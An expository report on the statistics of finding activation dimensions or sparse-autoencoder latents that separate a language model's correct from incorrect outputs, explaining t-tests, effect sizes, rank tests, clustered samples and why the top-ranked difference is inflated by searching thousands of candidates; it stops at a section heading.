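# Testing which dimensions separate two groups of model embeddings, and why the largest difference is overstated

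## Two groups of activation vectors and the question a test answers

Researchers often compare activation vectors dimension by dimension to study how a language model's correct outputs differ from its incorrect ones. These vectors are long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing a text. Researchers save the lists, sort them into a correct and an incorrect group, and run a t-test (a standard test for a difference between two averages) on each position in the list. They often report the position with the largest difference as the finding. Each test is sound by itself, but when researchers pick the largest of several thousand differences, part of its size is due to chance.

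### What the numbers are

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector (or, in some papers, a hidden state or an embedding). Each position in that list is a dimension. According to its model card, Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, which gives 131,072 numbers per token across all layers. Kimi K3, an open model roughly three hundred times as large, has 93 layers and 7,168 dimensions according to its card, or 666,624 numbers per token. Within each layer, a feed-forward block temporarily expands the vector, to 12,288 coordinates in Qwen3.5-9B. In this report, "neuron" means one of these expanded coordinates.

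Since a vector exists for every token at every layer, a researcher has to choose which to read. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe the two usual choices of token. One is the last token, whose vector can draw on everything before it. The other is the average over all tokens of the response. For a text of T tokens with vectors h₁ to h_T at some layer, the average is

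$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

and it has as many dimensions as a single vector. The argument for averaging, in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), is that deeper models may spread the trace of an error over many tokens instead of gathering it at the end. There are narrower choices too. According to *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the tokens that spell out the answer itself give substantially better error detection than the last token, but to find them one needs the right answer or a second model.

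Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, take the vector at the last token of the prompt, after the model has read the programming problem but before it writes anything. A difference between the two groups can then reflect how hard the problem is for the model, but not a specific mistake in the program it has yet to write.

The best reading position can depend on the benchmark. Ribeiro and colleagues compared 576 configurations of model, data, prompt and reading position, and the best position differed between their two benchmarks. A result found at one position also may not hold at another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction (a weighted combination of dimensions) to last-token vectors, then used it to score each token of a text and kept the highest score, which made separation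 worse in every case.

### Latents: a longer list of candidates

Many researchers doubt that single dimensions are the right unit to study, because one coordinate may respond to several unrelated concepts. They instead train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much smaller network, on the model's activation vectors. It converts each vector into a longer one, with almost every entry zero, and can approximately rebuild the original from it. Each coordinate of the longer vector is called a latent. *Position* (2025), which argues for using these networks, notes that the latents often match a single concept that a person could name. However, there are more latents to search than dimensions. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of sparse autoencoders for Qwen's models, includes one for each layer of the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, with sixteen latents for every dimension. At most 50 or 100 of them, depending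 on the version, are non-zero for any one token, but a researcher who does not know in advance which latents matter has to consider them all.

| What the researcher searches in Qwen3.5-9B | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Dimensions, one layer | 4,096 |
| Dimensions, all 32 layers | 131,072 |
| Neurons, all 32 layers | 393,216 |
| Latents, one layer | 65,536 |
| Latents, all 32 layers | 2,097,152 |

The comparison table in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists even wider open suites for Google's Gemma models, with up to 256,000 latents per layer.

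### How an output gets its label

Forming two groups requires a way to decide which outputs are correct. For code, unit tests do this by running a program on fixed inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, follow the common rule that a program is correct if it passes all its tests. Tahimic and Cheng use three tests per problem and count a program as incorrect if it fails any of them. Test results are about as objective as labels get, but a program can pass a small set of tests and still do the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues call their test suites only a "proxy for correctness".

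For questions with a known answer, a script can compare the output with the answer key. In multiple choice, the script only has to extract a letter, but in free text it needs a rule for what counts as a match. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, accept an output if it contains one of the listed answers word for word. Looser rules measure how many words the output shares with the reference answer. According to *CHORD* (2026), these rules are unreliable because they give low scores to correct answers in different words and can give high scores to fluent wrong answers.

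The third method is a judge, a second language model that takes the question, the accepted answers and the output, and returns a verdict. Judges can handle paraphrase, but they have biases. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts with human labels on 1,853 answers. The judge rejected 83 of the 980 answers that people had marked correct (8.5%) and accepted only 4 of the 873 that people had marked incorrect. The correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incompletely phrased. Other methods also err mostly in one direction. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the mistakes made by a strict check of whether the reference text implies the answer are mostly false alarms, while those made by ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, are mostly missed errors.

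Systematic labelling errors harm a comparison of groups more than random ones. Random errors mix the groups and make them look more alike. But if hedged, correct answers are regularly put in the group of incorrect answers, a dimension that tracks hedging will differ between the groups, and no statistical test on these labels can distinguish it from a dimension that tracks error. The definition of the groups can also introduce such a difference. For example, the protocol in *CHORD* groups abstentions with correct answers.

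### Why look for a dimension that separates the groups

Error detection is the most practical reason. Running tests or asking a stronger model takes time and money, whereas the model already produces activation vectors when it generates the output. Campos and colleagues note that developers already use probes, simple classifiers trained on activation vectors, as first-stage monitors that decide which outputs get a more expensive check. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) used a direction in activation space to choose among several candidate programs without running any of them. On one benchmark, this raised the share of problems solved by an average of 21.3% over taking the model's first attempt, compared with 17.7% for a ranking model built for the purpose.

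A classifier can predict well from activation vectors even when they add little to what simpler methods achieve. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports about 75% accuracy in predicting, from activations at the first output token, whether an answer would be correct. For one of its six models, Gemma 2 9B, a classifier on the activation vectors reached 78.5% on trivia questions, where always guessing "correct" would have reached 73.5%. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) makes a harder comparison. It first combines everything available without looking inside the model, such as the prompt, the text of the answer and the token probabilities, and then adds the activation vectors. Adding them raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on the other. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than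 a random member of the other, and 0.5 is chance.

Other researchers want an explanation. If one dimension or latent separates correct from incorrect outputs, they can look up which texts increase its value and form an idea of what the model represents when its output is wrong. This approach relies on the information being concentrated in a few dimensions or latents, but Campos and colleagues write that a concept such as "this program is correct" is typically spread across many dimensions. In that case each dimension carries only a weak share of the signal, and many dimensions separate the groups almost as well as the best one.

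Finally, researchers can use a dimension or latent to try to change a model's behaviour. In steering, they add a multiple of some direction to the activation vectors while the model is generating. *Qwen-Scope* describes a case where a model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared. The report also describes a procedure for finding latents to steer with, which is close to the one examined here. It averages each latent over two groups of examples and selects those with the largest differences.

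### "Is there a difference?" and "how large is it?"

Even if a dimension has nothing to do with correctness, its average over the correct outputs will not exactly equal its average over the incorrect ones, because any two samples from the same population differ a little. This is true even when the researcher chooses the dimension before looking at the data. A test therefore starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that correct and incorrect outputs in general do not differ on this dimension. Under that assumption, the gap in the sample is due only to which outputs the researcher happened to collect.

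The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It can be estimated by keeping the numbers fixed, randomly reassigning the labels "correct" and "incorrect", and recording the gap. Over ten thousand such shuffles, the share of gaps at least as large as the observed one is approximately the p-value. The t-test gets a similar figure from a formula. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. When the null hypothesis is true, one test in twenty will still be significant, and each such result is a false positive. The probability that the null hypothesis is true also depends on how common real differences are among the dimensions one might have tested, which the p-value does not take into account. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true.

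A test addresses whether the groups differ at all, and an effect size measures how large the difference is. The usual effect size for two groups is Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the within-group standard deviation, which is the typical spread among outputs of the same kind. At d = 0.5, the difference between the averages is half that spread.

The two answers can differ because the p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. Suppose the observed gap is a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100 outputs in each group, the p-value is about 0.48, which is little evidence of a difference. With 10,000 in each group, the same gap has a p-value of about 1.5 in a trillion. The difference is then almost certainly real, but it is almost useless for telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. If the values follow a bell curve, a random correct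 output exceeds a random incorrect one only about 53 times in 100. In small samples, even a large gap can have a high p-value. A gap of 0.8 standard deviations, large by most conventions, has a p-value of about 0.24 with five outputs per group. Someone building an error detector cares mostly about effect size, because a tiny p-value on a large dataset can come from a gap too small to be useful.

Yeom and colleagues compared 128 wrong and 840 right answers from the same model, all from cases where the model gave the correct answer a fair amount of probability. The highest probability on any single spelling of the correct answer averaged 0.26 when the model was wrong and 0.78 when it was right. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁸⁰, so there is a difference, and the effect size d was 2.98, so the groups hardly overlap.

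### The running example

The rest of this report uses one example. A researcher has 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs from one model, each written for a different problem. (Outputs for the same problem resemble one another, so 200 outputs that shared problems would amount to fewer than 200 independent observations.) The researcher has chosen one layer and the last token, so each output has a single activation vector of 4,096 dimensions, and the data form a table with 200 rows and 4,096 columns. The procedure then has four steps.

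1. Collect: run the model, label each output and save its activation vector.
2. Test: for each dimension, compute the average in both groups, the t-statistic (the difference between the averages divided by its estimated standard error) and the p-value.
3. Rank: sort the 4,096 dimensions by the size of the t-statistic, ignoring its sign.
4. Report: present the dimension at the top, with its p-value and effect size, as the one that separates correct from incorrect outputs.

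Published work follows this outline with variations. Tahimic and Cheng, for instance, rank latents instead of dimensions and take the maximum over all 26 layers of their model. In each version, the p-value and effect size in step four come from formulas meant for a dimension chosen in advance. Here, the dimension is chosen by its rank on the same 200 outputs used to calculate both figures, and chance variation in those outputs can raise a dimension's rank just as a real difference can.

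## The statistic calculated for each dimension

In step two of the running example, the researcher computes one number per dimension, usually a t-statistic, which comes in three versions. Some researchers instead use an effect size or a test based on ranks, and for latents they may count how often each one is non-zero. These statistics mostly agree on bell-shaped data, but the values in activation vectors often aren't bell-shaped, and then the choice of statistic can determine which dimension ranks first.

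### Three versions of t

On a given dimension, let the n₁ correct outputs have mean x̄₁ and standard deviation s₁, and the n₂ incorrect outputs mean x̄₂ and standard deviation s₂. Student's t-statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s_p\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}}, \qquad s_p^2=\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2+(n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}$$

The pooled standard deviation s_p combines the spread of both groups, which makes sense if the true spread is the same in both. The p-value comes from a t-distribution with n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom. For 200 outputs, this distribution is very close to the normal distribution.

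Welch's t-statistic drops the assumption of equal spread and gives each group its own term:

$$t_W = \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\left(\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}\right)^2}{\frac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1}+\frac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}}$$

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. If the groups are the same size, both formulas give exactly the same t and only the degrees of freedom differ. With unequal groups, the results can be far apart. Welch's version loses very little when the spreads are equal, so it is the better default for two separate sets of outputs.

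The paired t-statistic is for outputs that come in matched pairs, for example one correct and one incorrect program for each of n problems. The researcher subtracts within each pair and tests whether the average difference D̄ is zero:

$$t_P = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}$$

with s_D the standard deviation of the differences and n − 1 degrees of freedom. Anything the two outputs of a pair have in common, such as the topic of the problem, cancels in the subtraction.

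### One dimension worked through

Suppose the correct outputs average 0.42 on one dimension and the incorrect ones average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.40 in both groups. With 100 outputs per group, the standard error is 0.40 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.0566. So t = 0.12 / 0.0566 ≈ 2.1, and the p-value is about 0.035.

Cohen's d is the same gap divided by s_p alone. Student's t divides it by s_p and by the square root as well, so multiplying t by the square root recovers d:

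$$d = t\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Here d = 2.12 × 0.141 = 0.30. For a dimension chosen in advance, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.58, so 200 outputs give only a rough estimate of the effect size.

If the values in both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, d also determines the AUROC. Draw one correct and one incorrect output at random. Their difference follows a bell curve too, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance 2σ², because the variances of independent draws add up. The probability that the difference is positive is therefore

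$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. For d = 0.30 this gives Φ(0.21) ≈ 0.58, not far above chance despite the significant p-value.

Pairing the outputs changes t but not the gap between the group means. If the same values came from 100 problems with one correct and one incorrect output each, and the paired values had a correlation r of 0.5, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.04. Then t would be 3.0 and the p-value about 0.003, while d would still be 0.30. For a paired t, d = t × √(2(1 − r)/n). The formula for separate groups would overstate d.

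### Different statistics, different winners

The group sizes are the same for every dimension, so d is Student's t times a constant, and both give the same ranking. Raw mean differences and AUROC can each put another dimension first. Here are three invented dimensions with 100 outputs per group:

| Dimension | Raw gap | Standard deviation | t | d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large scale | 2.00 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
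| Worked example | 0.12 | 0.40 | 2.12 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| A few extreme values | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.70 |

The large-scale dimension has the largest raw gap only because all its values are large. On the last dimension, 96 outputs in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1, and the centres of the two curves are 0.08 apart. The other four outputs in each group are far from the rest, two at +4 and two at −4. They inflate the standard deviation so much that t and d are close to zero, although this dimension orders the two groups better than either of the others.

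*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) looks for neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. It also requires a large Cohen's d, because outliers can sway the raw difference. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) compares texts in which a model uses a certain vocabulary with two other sets of texts. It divides each set of mean differences by its standard deviation across all latents, then averages the two results. This standardisation uses the same divisor for every latent, so it doesn't correct for a latent that is noisy or has a large scale. The paper reports that the latent with the largest raw difference in one of the comparisons does not rank first in the combined ranking.

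AUROC is the natural choice for an error detector, which has to put incorrect outputs on one side of a threshold. The raw gap between the groups is more useful for steering the model, which requires knowing how far to move the activations.

### Rank tests

The Mann-Whitney test replaces values with ranks. The researcher sorts all 200 outputs by their value on a dimension, numbers them from 1 to 200, and adds up the ranks R₁ of the correct ones. Subtracting the smallest possible sum leaves U, the number of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct output has the higher value. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the AUROC:

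$$U = R_1 - \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \frac{U}{n_1 n_2}$$

If the groups do not differ, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂)), or 0.041 here. The worked example's AUROC of 0.584 is 2.05 standard deviations above 0.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.04, close to the t-test's 0.035. On the dimension with a few extreme values, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.50, while the Mann-Whitney test gives one of about 1.4 in a million.

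*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to rank neurons by how well they separate hallucinated from correct answers to medical questions. A neuron whose activation is lower for hallucinations is as useful as one whose activation is higher, so the paper takes the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. This folded score cannot fall below 0.5. With 100 outputs per group, a neuron unrelated to correctness would average 0.53, so the baseline for a folded score is 0.53 rather than 0.5.

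Some researchers mix the two families. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) applies the Mann-Whitney test to each latent but measures the size of the difference with Cohen's d, so the p-value is based on ranks and the effect size on means. For the dimension with extreme values, this would give a tiny p-value and a d of 0.09, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the separation is real but negligible. An AUROC would fit the test better because it is also based on ranks.

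For matched pairs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is the rank-based alternative to the paired t-test. The researcher computes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the differences are symmetric around zero, the ranks of the positive and negative differences should have about the same total. A single huge difference has limited influence on the result because it counts only as the highest rank.

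### How often a latent fires

A latent "fires" on an output when its value is not zero. Its mean over a group is the share of outputs on which it fires times its average strength when it fires, so a difference in one can offset a difference in the other. For example, a latent that fires on 20% of correct outputs at strength 5 and on 10% of incorrect outputs at strength 10 has a mean of 1 in both groups. Comparing the firing frequencies as well can reveal differences that the means hide. One suitable test is Fisher's exact test, which computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if firing were unrelated to the label.

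In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report enough detail to compare the statistics. They gave GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, 300 prompts that each end just before a person's name, and the model got 239 right and 61 wrong. They then tested 24,576 latents. The top one fired on 42 of the 61 failures (69%) and 3 of the 239 successes (1.3%). Its d was 2.93, for which the bell-curve formula predicts an AUROC of 0.98, but the measured AUROC was 0.839.

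The shortfall arises because the latent does not fire on 19 of the failures. However strongly it fires on the other 42, it cannot separate those 19 from the successes on which it also does not fire. If a latent is only ever on or off, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between its firing frequencies in the two groups, because pairs in which it is on for both outputs or off for both are ties and count as half. Here that gives 0.5 + (0.69 − 0.01)/2 ≈ 0.84.

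*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranks latents by d, checks the ranking against AUROC and the ratio of firing frequencies, and finds consistent results across all three. However, ratios can be misleading for rare latents. A latent that fires on two of 100 incorrect outputs and no correct ones has an infinite ratio, but the difference in frequency is two percentage points.

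### Zeros, extreme values and unequal spread

The t-test's p-value formula is exact for normally distributed data and a good approximation when averaging many values that vary moderately. It is less reliable for a latent that fires on only a handful of outputs, because almost all the values being averaged are zero. If a latent fires at equal strength on six of the 200 outputs, all of them incorrect, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.013. Counting the ways six firings can fall into two groups of 100 gives 0.029, more than twice as much.

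Rank tests handle zeros correctly only if tied values share the average of their ranks. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) describes an error caused by ranking ties differently. Agate searched 65,536 latents that are zero more than 99% of the time for ones that separate two kinds of image, such as ducks and rabbits. The first version of the code sorted the values with a standard function that leaves ties in their original row order, and the rows for one kind of image came before those for the other. If a latent were zero on all 200 outputs in the running example, this sort would rank rows 1–100 below rows 101–200, and the latent would appear to separate the groups perfectly. With average ranks, its AUROC is 0.5.

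In each of Agate's six pairs of image types, the faulty code produced between 9,551 and 14,636 false candidates for the type in the later rows and at most 297 for the other type. The code raised no warning, and the AUROC values looked plausible. The imbalance disappeared when Agate switched to average ranks.

An extreme value on a single output can lower t even while it widens the raw gap. If one correct output's value in the worked example is changed to 40, about a hundred standard deviations away, the raw gap grows from 0.12 to 0.52, but the standard error grows proportionally more, and t falls from 2.1 to 1.3. As the value grows further, t approaches 1, so a single outlier can hide a real difference but cannot make a dimension significant. The AUROC changes by at most 0.01, because the output is only one of 100 in its group. Large values on every output of a dimension don't cause this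 problem, since t and d do not depend on the unit of measurement.

Unequal spread distorts Student's test most when the groups differ in size. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures imply that their latent has a standard deviation of about 6.9 on failures and 1.7 on successes. They used Welch's formula and got t = 11.4. Student's formula would have given about 20, because the 239 successes, which vary little, dominate the pooled standard deviation and make the average of the 61 failures look more precise than it is. If a latent had these spreads and group sizes but no difference in means, Student's test would give p < 0.05 about 27% of the time.

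The conversion to d can also give the wrong value here, because the formula is for Student's t. Applied to Welch's t of 11.4, it would give 1.6 instead of 2.93. Neither problem occurs in the running example, because the groups are the same size.

### Several outputs from one question

The running example has one output per problem, but researchers often sample several outputs per problem because it is an easy way to get more data. The tests for separate groups then treat related outputs as independent observations.

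The size of the error depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of a dimension's variance within a group that comes from differences between questions. Suppose each question contributes m outputs, all to the same group, as happens when the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong. The variance of a group mean over n outputs is then

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

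The usual formula omits the term in brackets, which makes t too large by a factor of that term's square root. The last column below shows how often a dimension with no real difference would pass the 0.05 threshold, assuming many questions.

| Outputs per question | ρ | t is too large by a factor of | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 16% |
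| 10 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 55% |

If the 100 outputs in each group of the worked example came from only ten questions, and ρ was 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 27 independent outputs. The correct t would be 1.1 instead of 2.1, and the p-value about 0.28 instead of 0.035.

Large samples per question are common. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew 100 completions for each of 40 prompts from two of their models. If ρ were 0.1, the 2,000 completions for half of the prompts would carry about as much information as 180 independent ones. Their permutation test reassigns completions to groups one at a time, which treats completions of the same prompt as independent. They also checked their results with cluster resampling, and the top latents of one model were stable. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026)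 acknowledges a similar flaw in one of its tests, which reuses the same items under several interventions and therefore produces p-values that are too small.

Clusters can also form without repeated sampling. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated their 300 prompts from templates, and each prompt mentions one of eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. The top latent's activation is near zero except on the prompts with keys. The t of 11.4 is calculated from 300 observations, but the data contain only eight observations about which objects cause failures, and one of them accounts for nearly the whole effect.

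The simplest remedy is to average the outputs for each question and run the test on those averages. With ten questions per group, the test then uses 20 averages and gives a valid p-value. If the model answers some questions both correctly and incorrectly, the researcher can average the correct and incorrect outputs separately for each question and use a paired test. Ignoring the clusters in that case may make t too small, because the standard error still includes differences between questions that pairing would cancel.

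### Karwa and Singh's importance score

*Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (Karwa and Singh, 2025) applies this dimension-by-dimension approach to grammar and meaning instead of correctness. Karwa and Singh used a language model to write 1,000 sentence pairs for each of several properties. For negation, a pair might be "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". A control set pairs unrelated sentences. They averaged the final-layer vectors of each sentence in three older, small models (BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet) and ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each dimension (BERT has 768).

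They then combined the p-value with two other measures. One is mutual information, which measures how much a dimension's value reveals about which sentence of the pair it came from. The other is the dimension's weight in a classifier that repeatedly drops its least useful inputs, with a weight of zero for dimensions it has dropped. The result is the Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score:

$$\text{EDI} = 0.6\,(-\log p) + 0.2\,M + 0.2\,R$$

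where M is the mutual information and R the absolute weight. Karwa and Singh rescale the terms so that the score lies between 0 and 1.

Testing 768 dimensions normally calls for a multiple-comparison correction, a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests. Karwa and Singh explain in a footnote that they apply none because they "do not use the p-value to directly accept or reject any hypothesis", only to weight dimensions. This is right for the score itself, because the simplest correction multiplies every p-value by 768, which subtracts the same constant from every −log p, and the rescaling removes that constant. The scores would not change as long as no corrected p-value reaches the maximum of 1.

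However, they use the p-values both as weights and to decide which dimensions are significant. They report that the control and synonym pairs have no significant dimensions, and they describe the test as a safeguard against random variation. The number of tests matters for these decisions.

Because of the rescaling, the dimension with the smallest p-value for each property gets the maximum value on the p-value term, whether that p-value is 10⁻⁵⁰ or 0.01. A high score therefore shows only that a dimension scores higher than the others for the same property. For example, the synonym pairs have no significant dimension, but their top BERT dimension scores 0.8751, close to the 0.8911 of the top dimension for intensifiers such as "surprisingly". Both exceed the 0.8 cutoff that Karwa and Singh use to select the most relevant dimensions.

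The control pairs' top score, 0.3683, may be low only because of how the score is calculated. All 768 dimensions had equivalent p-values, so the p-value term could not affect their ranking. If that term contributed nothing, the highest possible score was 0.4. The equivalent p-values are also strange, because uncorrected p-values for unrelated sentences should spread out between 0 and 1, with about 38 of the 768 below 0.05. A correction that raised them all to 1 would make them equal, but that is hard to reconcile with the footnote.

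None of this casts much doubt on the strongest results. For negation, a classifier using all of BERT's dimensions identified the negated sentence with 99% accuracy on test data. The 11 highest-scoring dimensions reached 95% of that accuracy, while the 100 lowest-scoring ones together reached only 58%. The synonym result is less informative than it seems, because there is no natural reason to put either synonym's sentence first. Karwa and Singh note that swapping the sentences would not make the data inconsistent. A paired test detects a shift in a consistent direction, so it cannot find one if the order within each pair is arbitrary.

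### Comparing whole vectors: a study from 2024

An older approach avoids the search by comparing whole vectors. Goloviznina and Kotelnikov (2024), in *I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering*, took 200 Russian reading-comprehension questions, each with five true and five false answers, and ran them through three models with about seven billion parameters each. For each answer, they took the last token's vector at every layer and computed its cosine similarity to the vectors of the true and the false answers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. They then averaged the similarities over answers and layers.

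In Llama 2, the average similarity was 0.824 between true answers and the group of true answers, 0.779 between false answers and the group of false answers, and 0.734 across groups. The t-tests gave p-values of about 10⁻³⁸ for true answers and 10⁻¹¹ for false ones, and the other two models gave similar results. Goloviznina and Kotelnikov concluded that correct and incorrect answers occupy separate regions of the model's activation space.

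With only two tests per model, chance is not a serious worry here. The tests assumed independent samples even though both averages came from the same 200 questions, but a paired test would probably have given even smaller p-values. The main weakness is the comparison, because similarity within a group can be high for reasons unrelated to truth.

One reason is how they built the groups. Many questions had only two or three answers of each kind, so they added paraphrases by GPT-4 Turbo to bring each group up to five. In their example, the false answers include "The servants reported that Anna died half an hour ago" and three rewordings of it, which would resemble one another in any model whose embeddings reflect what a sentence is about. True answers have a further reason to be similar, since they all have to give the same information, while false answers can be wrong in different ways.

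A second possible reason is that the averages include each answer's similarity to itself. The paper defines an answer's similarity to a group as its average similarity to all answers in the group, but does not make clear whether that includes the answer itself. If it does, one of the five values is always 1. Removing it would lower the figure for false answers in Llama 2 from 0.779 to (5 × 0.779 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.724, which is below the 0.734 across groups. The figure for false answers would also fall below the figure across groups in the other two models, and only the true answers would still be closer to their own group.

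A fairer test would leave out each answer's similarity to itself and compare only answers that people wrote independently. It would also need a baseline for shared content, such as two groups of paraphrases, each built from a different true answer. If those groups separated just as clearly, the original gap would reflect the answers' content rather than their truth.

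## How large the largest difference gets when there is none

Suppose no dimension is related to correctness. The researcher in the running example could create this situation by shuffling the 200 labels, so that "correct" and "incorrect" name two random halves of the data. The procedure would still select a dimension with a small p-value and an effect size that looks worth reporting. If the dimensions are independent, the typical values of both depend only on the number of outputs and the number of dimensions searched.

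### About 205 significant dimensions

If no dimension differs between the groups, 4,096 tests at a threshold of 0.05 still give 4,096 × 0.05 ≈ 205 significant dimensions on average. About 41 of them also pass a threshold of 0.01, and about 4 pass 0.001. If the dimensions are independent, the probability of finding no significant dimension is 0.95⁴⁰⁹⁶, or less than 1 in 10⁹¹.

The average of 205 false positives also holds for correlated dimensions, but correlation makes the count vary more. With independent dimensions, the count is between about 178 and 232 in 95% of datasets. If many dimensions rise and fall together, most datasets contain fewer than 205 and a few contain far more. A researcher who finds 400 significant dimensions therefore cannot conclude from the count alone that some of the differences are real.

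The problem is larger with sparse autoencoder latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the example of an autoencoder with 32,000 latents, which would produce 1,600 false positives at the same threshold. According to the paper, interpretability researchers often report correlations "without accounting for multiple comparisons".

### The distribution of the maximum

The researcher reports only the top dimension, so the relevant quantity is the largest of the 4,096 values of |t|. Let F(x) be the probability that |t| is at most x for a single dimension with no real difference. The largest of m values is at most x only if every one of them is, and for independent dimensions these probabilities multiply:

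$$P\left(\max_{i \le m} |t_i| \le x\right) = F(x)^m$$

With 100 outputs per group, a single null dimension has |t| above 3 only about 0.3% of the time. But the chance that all 4,096 dimensions stay below 3 is F(3)⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about four in a million, so the largest |t| practically always exceeds 3. It exceeds 4 in 31% of searches and 5 in 0.5%. It lies between 3.4 and 4.5 in 90% of searches, and its average is 3.88. The usual formula gives a largest |t| of this size a p-value of about 0.0002, even though the groups don't differ in any dimension.

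A common approximation for the average maximum is √(2 ln m). It is really an upper bound, and *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof. Take N variables X₁ to X_N, each with a standard normal distribution, and any positive number λ. Then

$$E[\max X_i] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln E\left[e^{\lambda \max X_i}\right] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \sum_{i=1}^{N} E\left[e^{\lambda X_i}\right] = \frac{\ln N}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

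The first inequality is Jensen's. The exponential function curves upwards, so the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because the largest of N positive terms is at most their sum. The final equality holds because the average of e^{λX} for a standard normal X is e^{λ²/2}. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N).

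The researcher ignores the sign of t, so the largest |t| is the largest of 2m numbers, the m values tᵢ and their negatives. These numbers are not independent, but the proof does not require them to be. The bound for 4,096 dimensions is therefore √(2 ln 8,192) = 4.25 rather than √(2 ln 4,096) = 4.08.

The true average for 4,096 independent normal variables is 3.80, so the bound overshoots by 0.44, or 12%. The overshoot shrinks slowly and is still 8% at 400,000 candidates. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, quotes a more accurate formula for s independent normal variables:

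$$E[\max] \approx \sqrt{2\ln s} - \frac{\ln\ln s + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8\ln s}}$$

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. For s = 8,192 this gives 3.82, only 0.02 too high. The t-distribution for 200 outputs has slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, which adds another 0.08 to the true average and brings it to 3.88.

*Notes on constants for maxima of Rademacher averages* (2026) proves that the largest absolute value among m independent normal variables averages at least 0.958 × √(ln 2m), or 2.88 here. The upper bound is 1.414 × √(ln 2m), so the maximum grows roughly in proportion to √(ln 2m). Searching a hundred times as many dimensions raises the largest |t| by only about 1.

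### What this means for effect sizes

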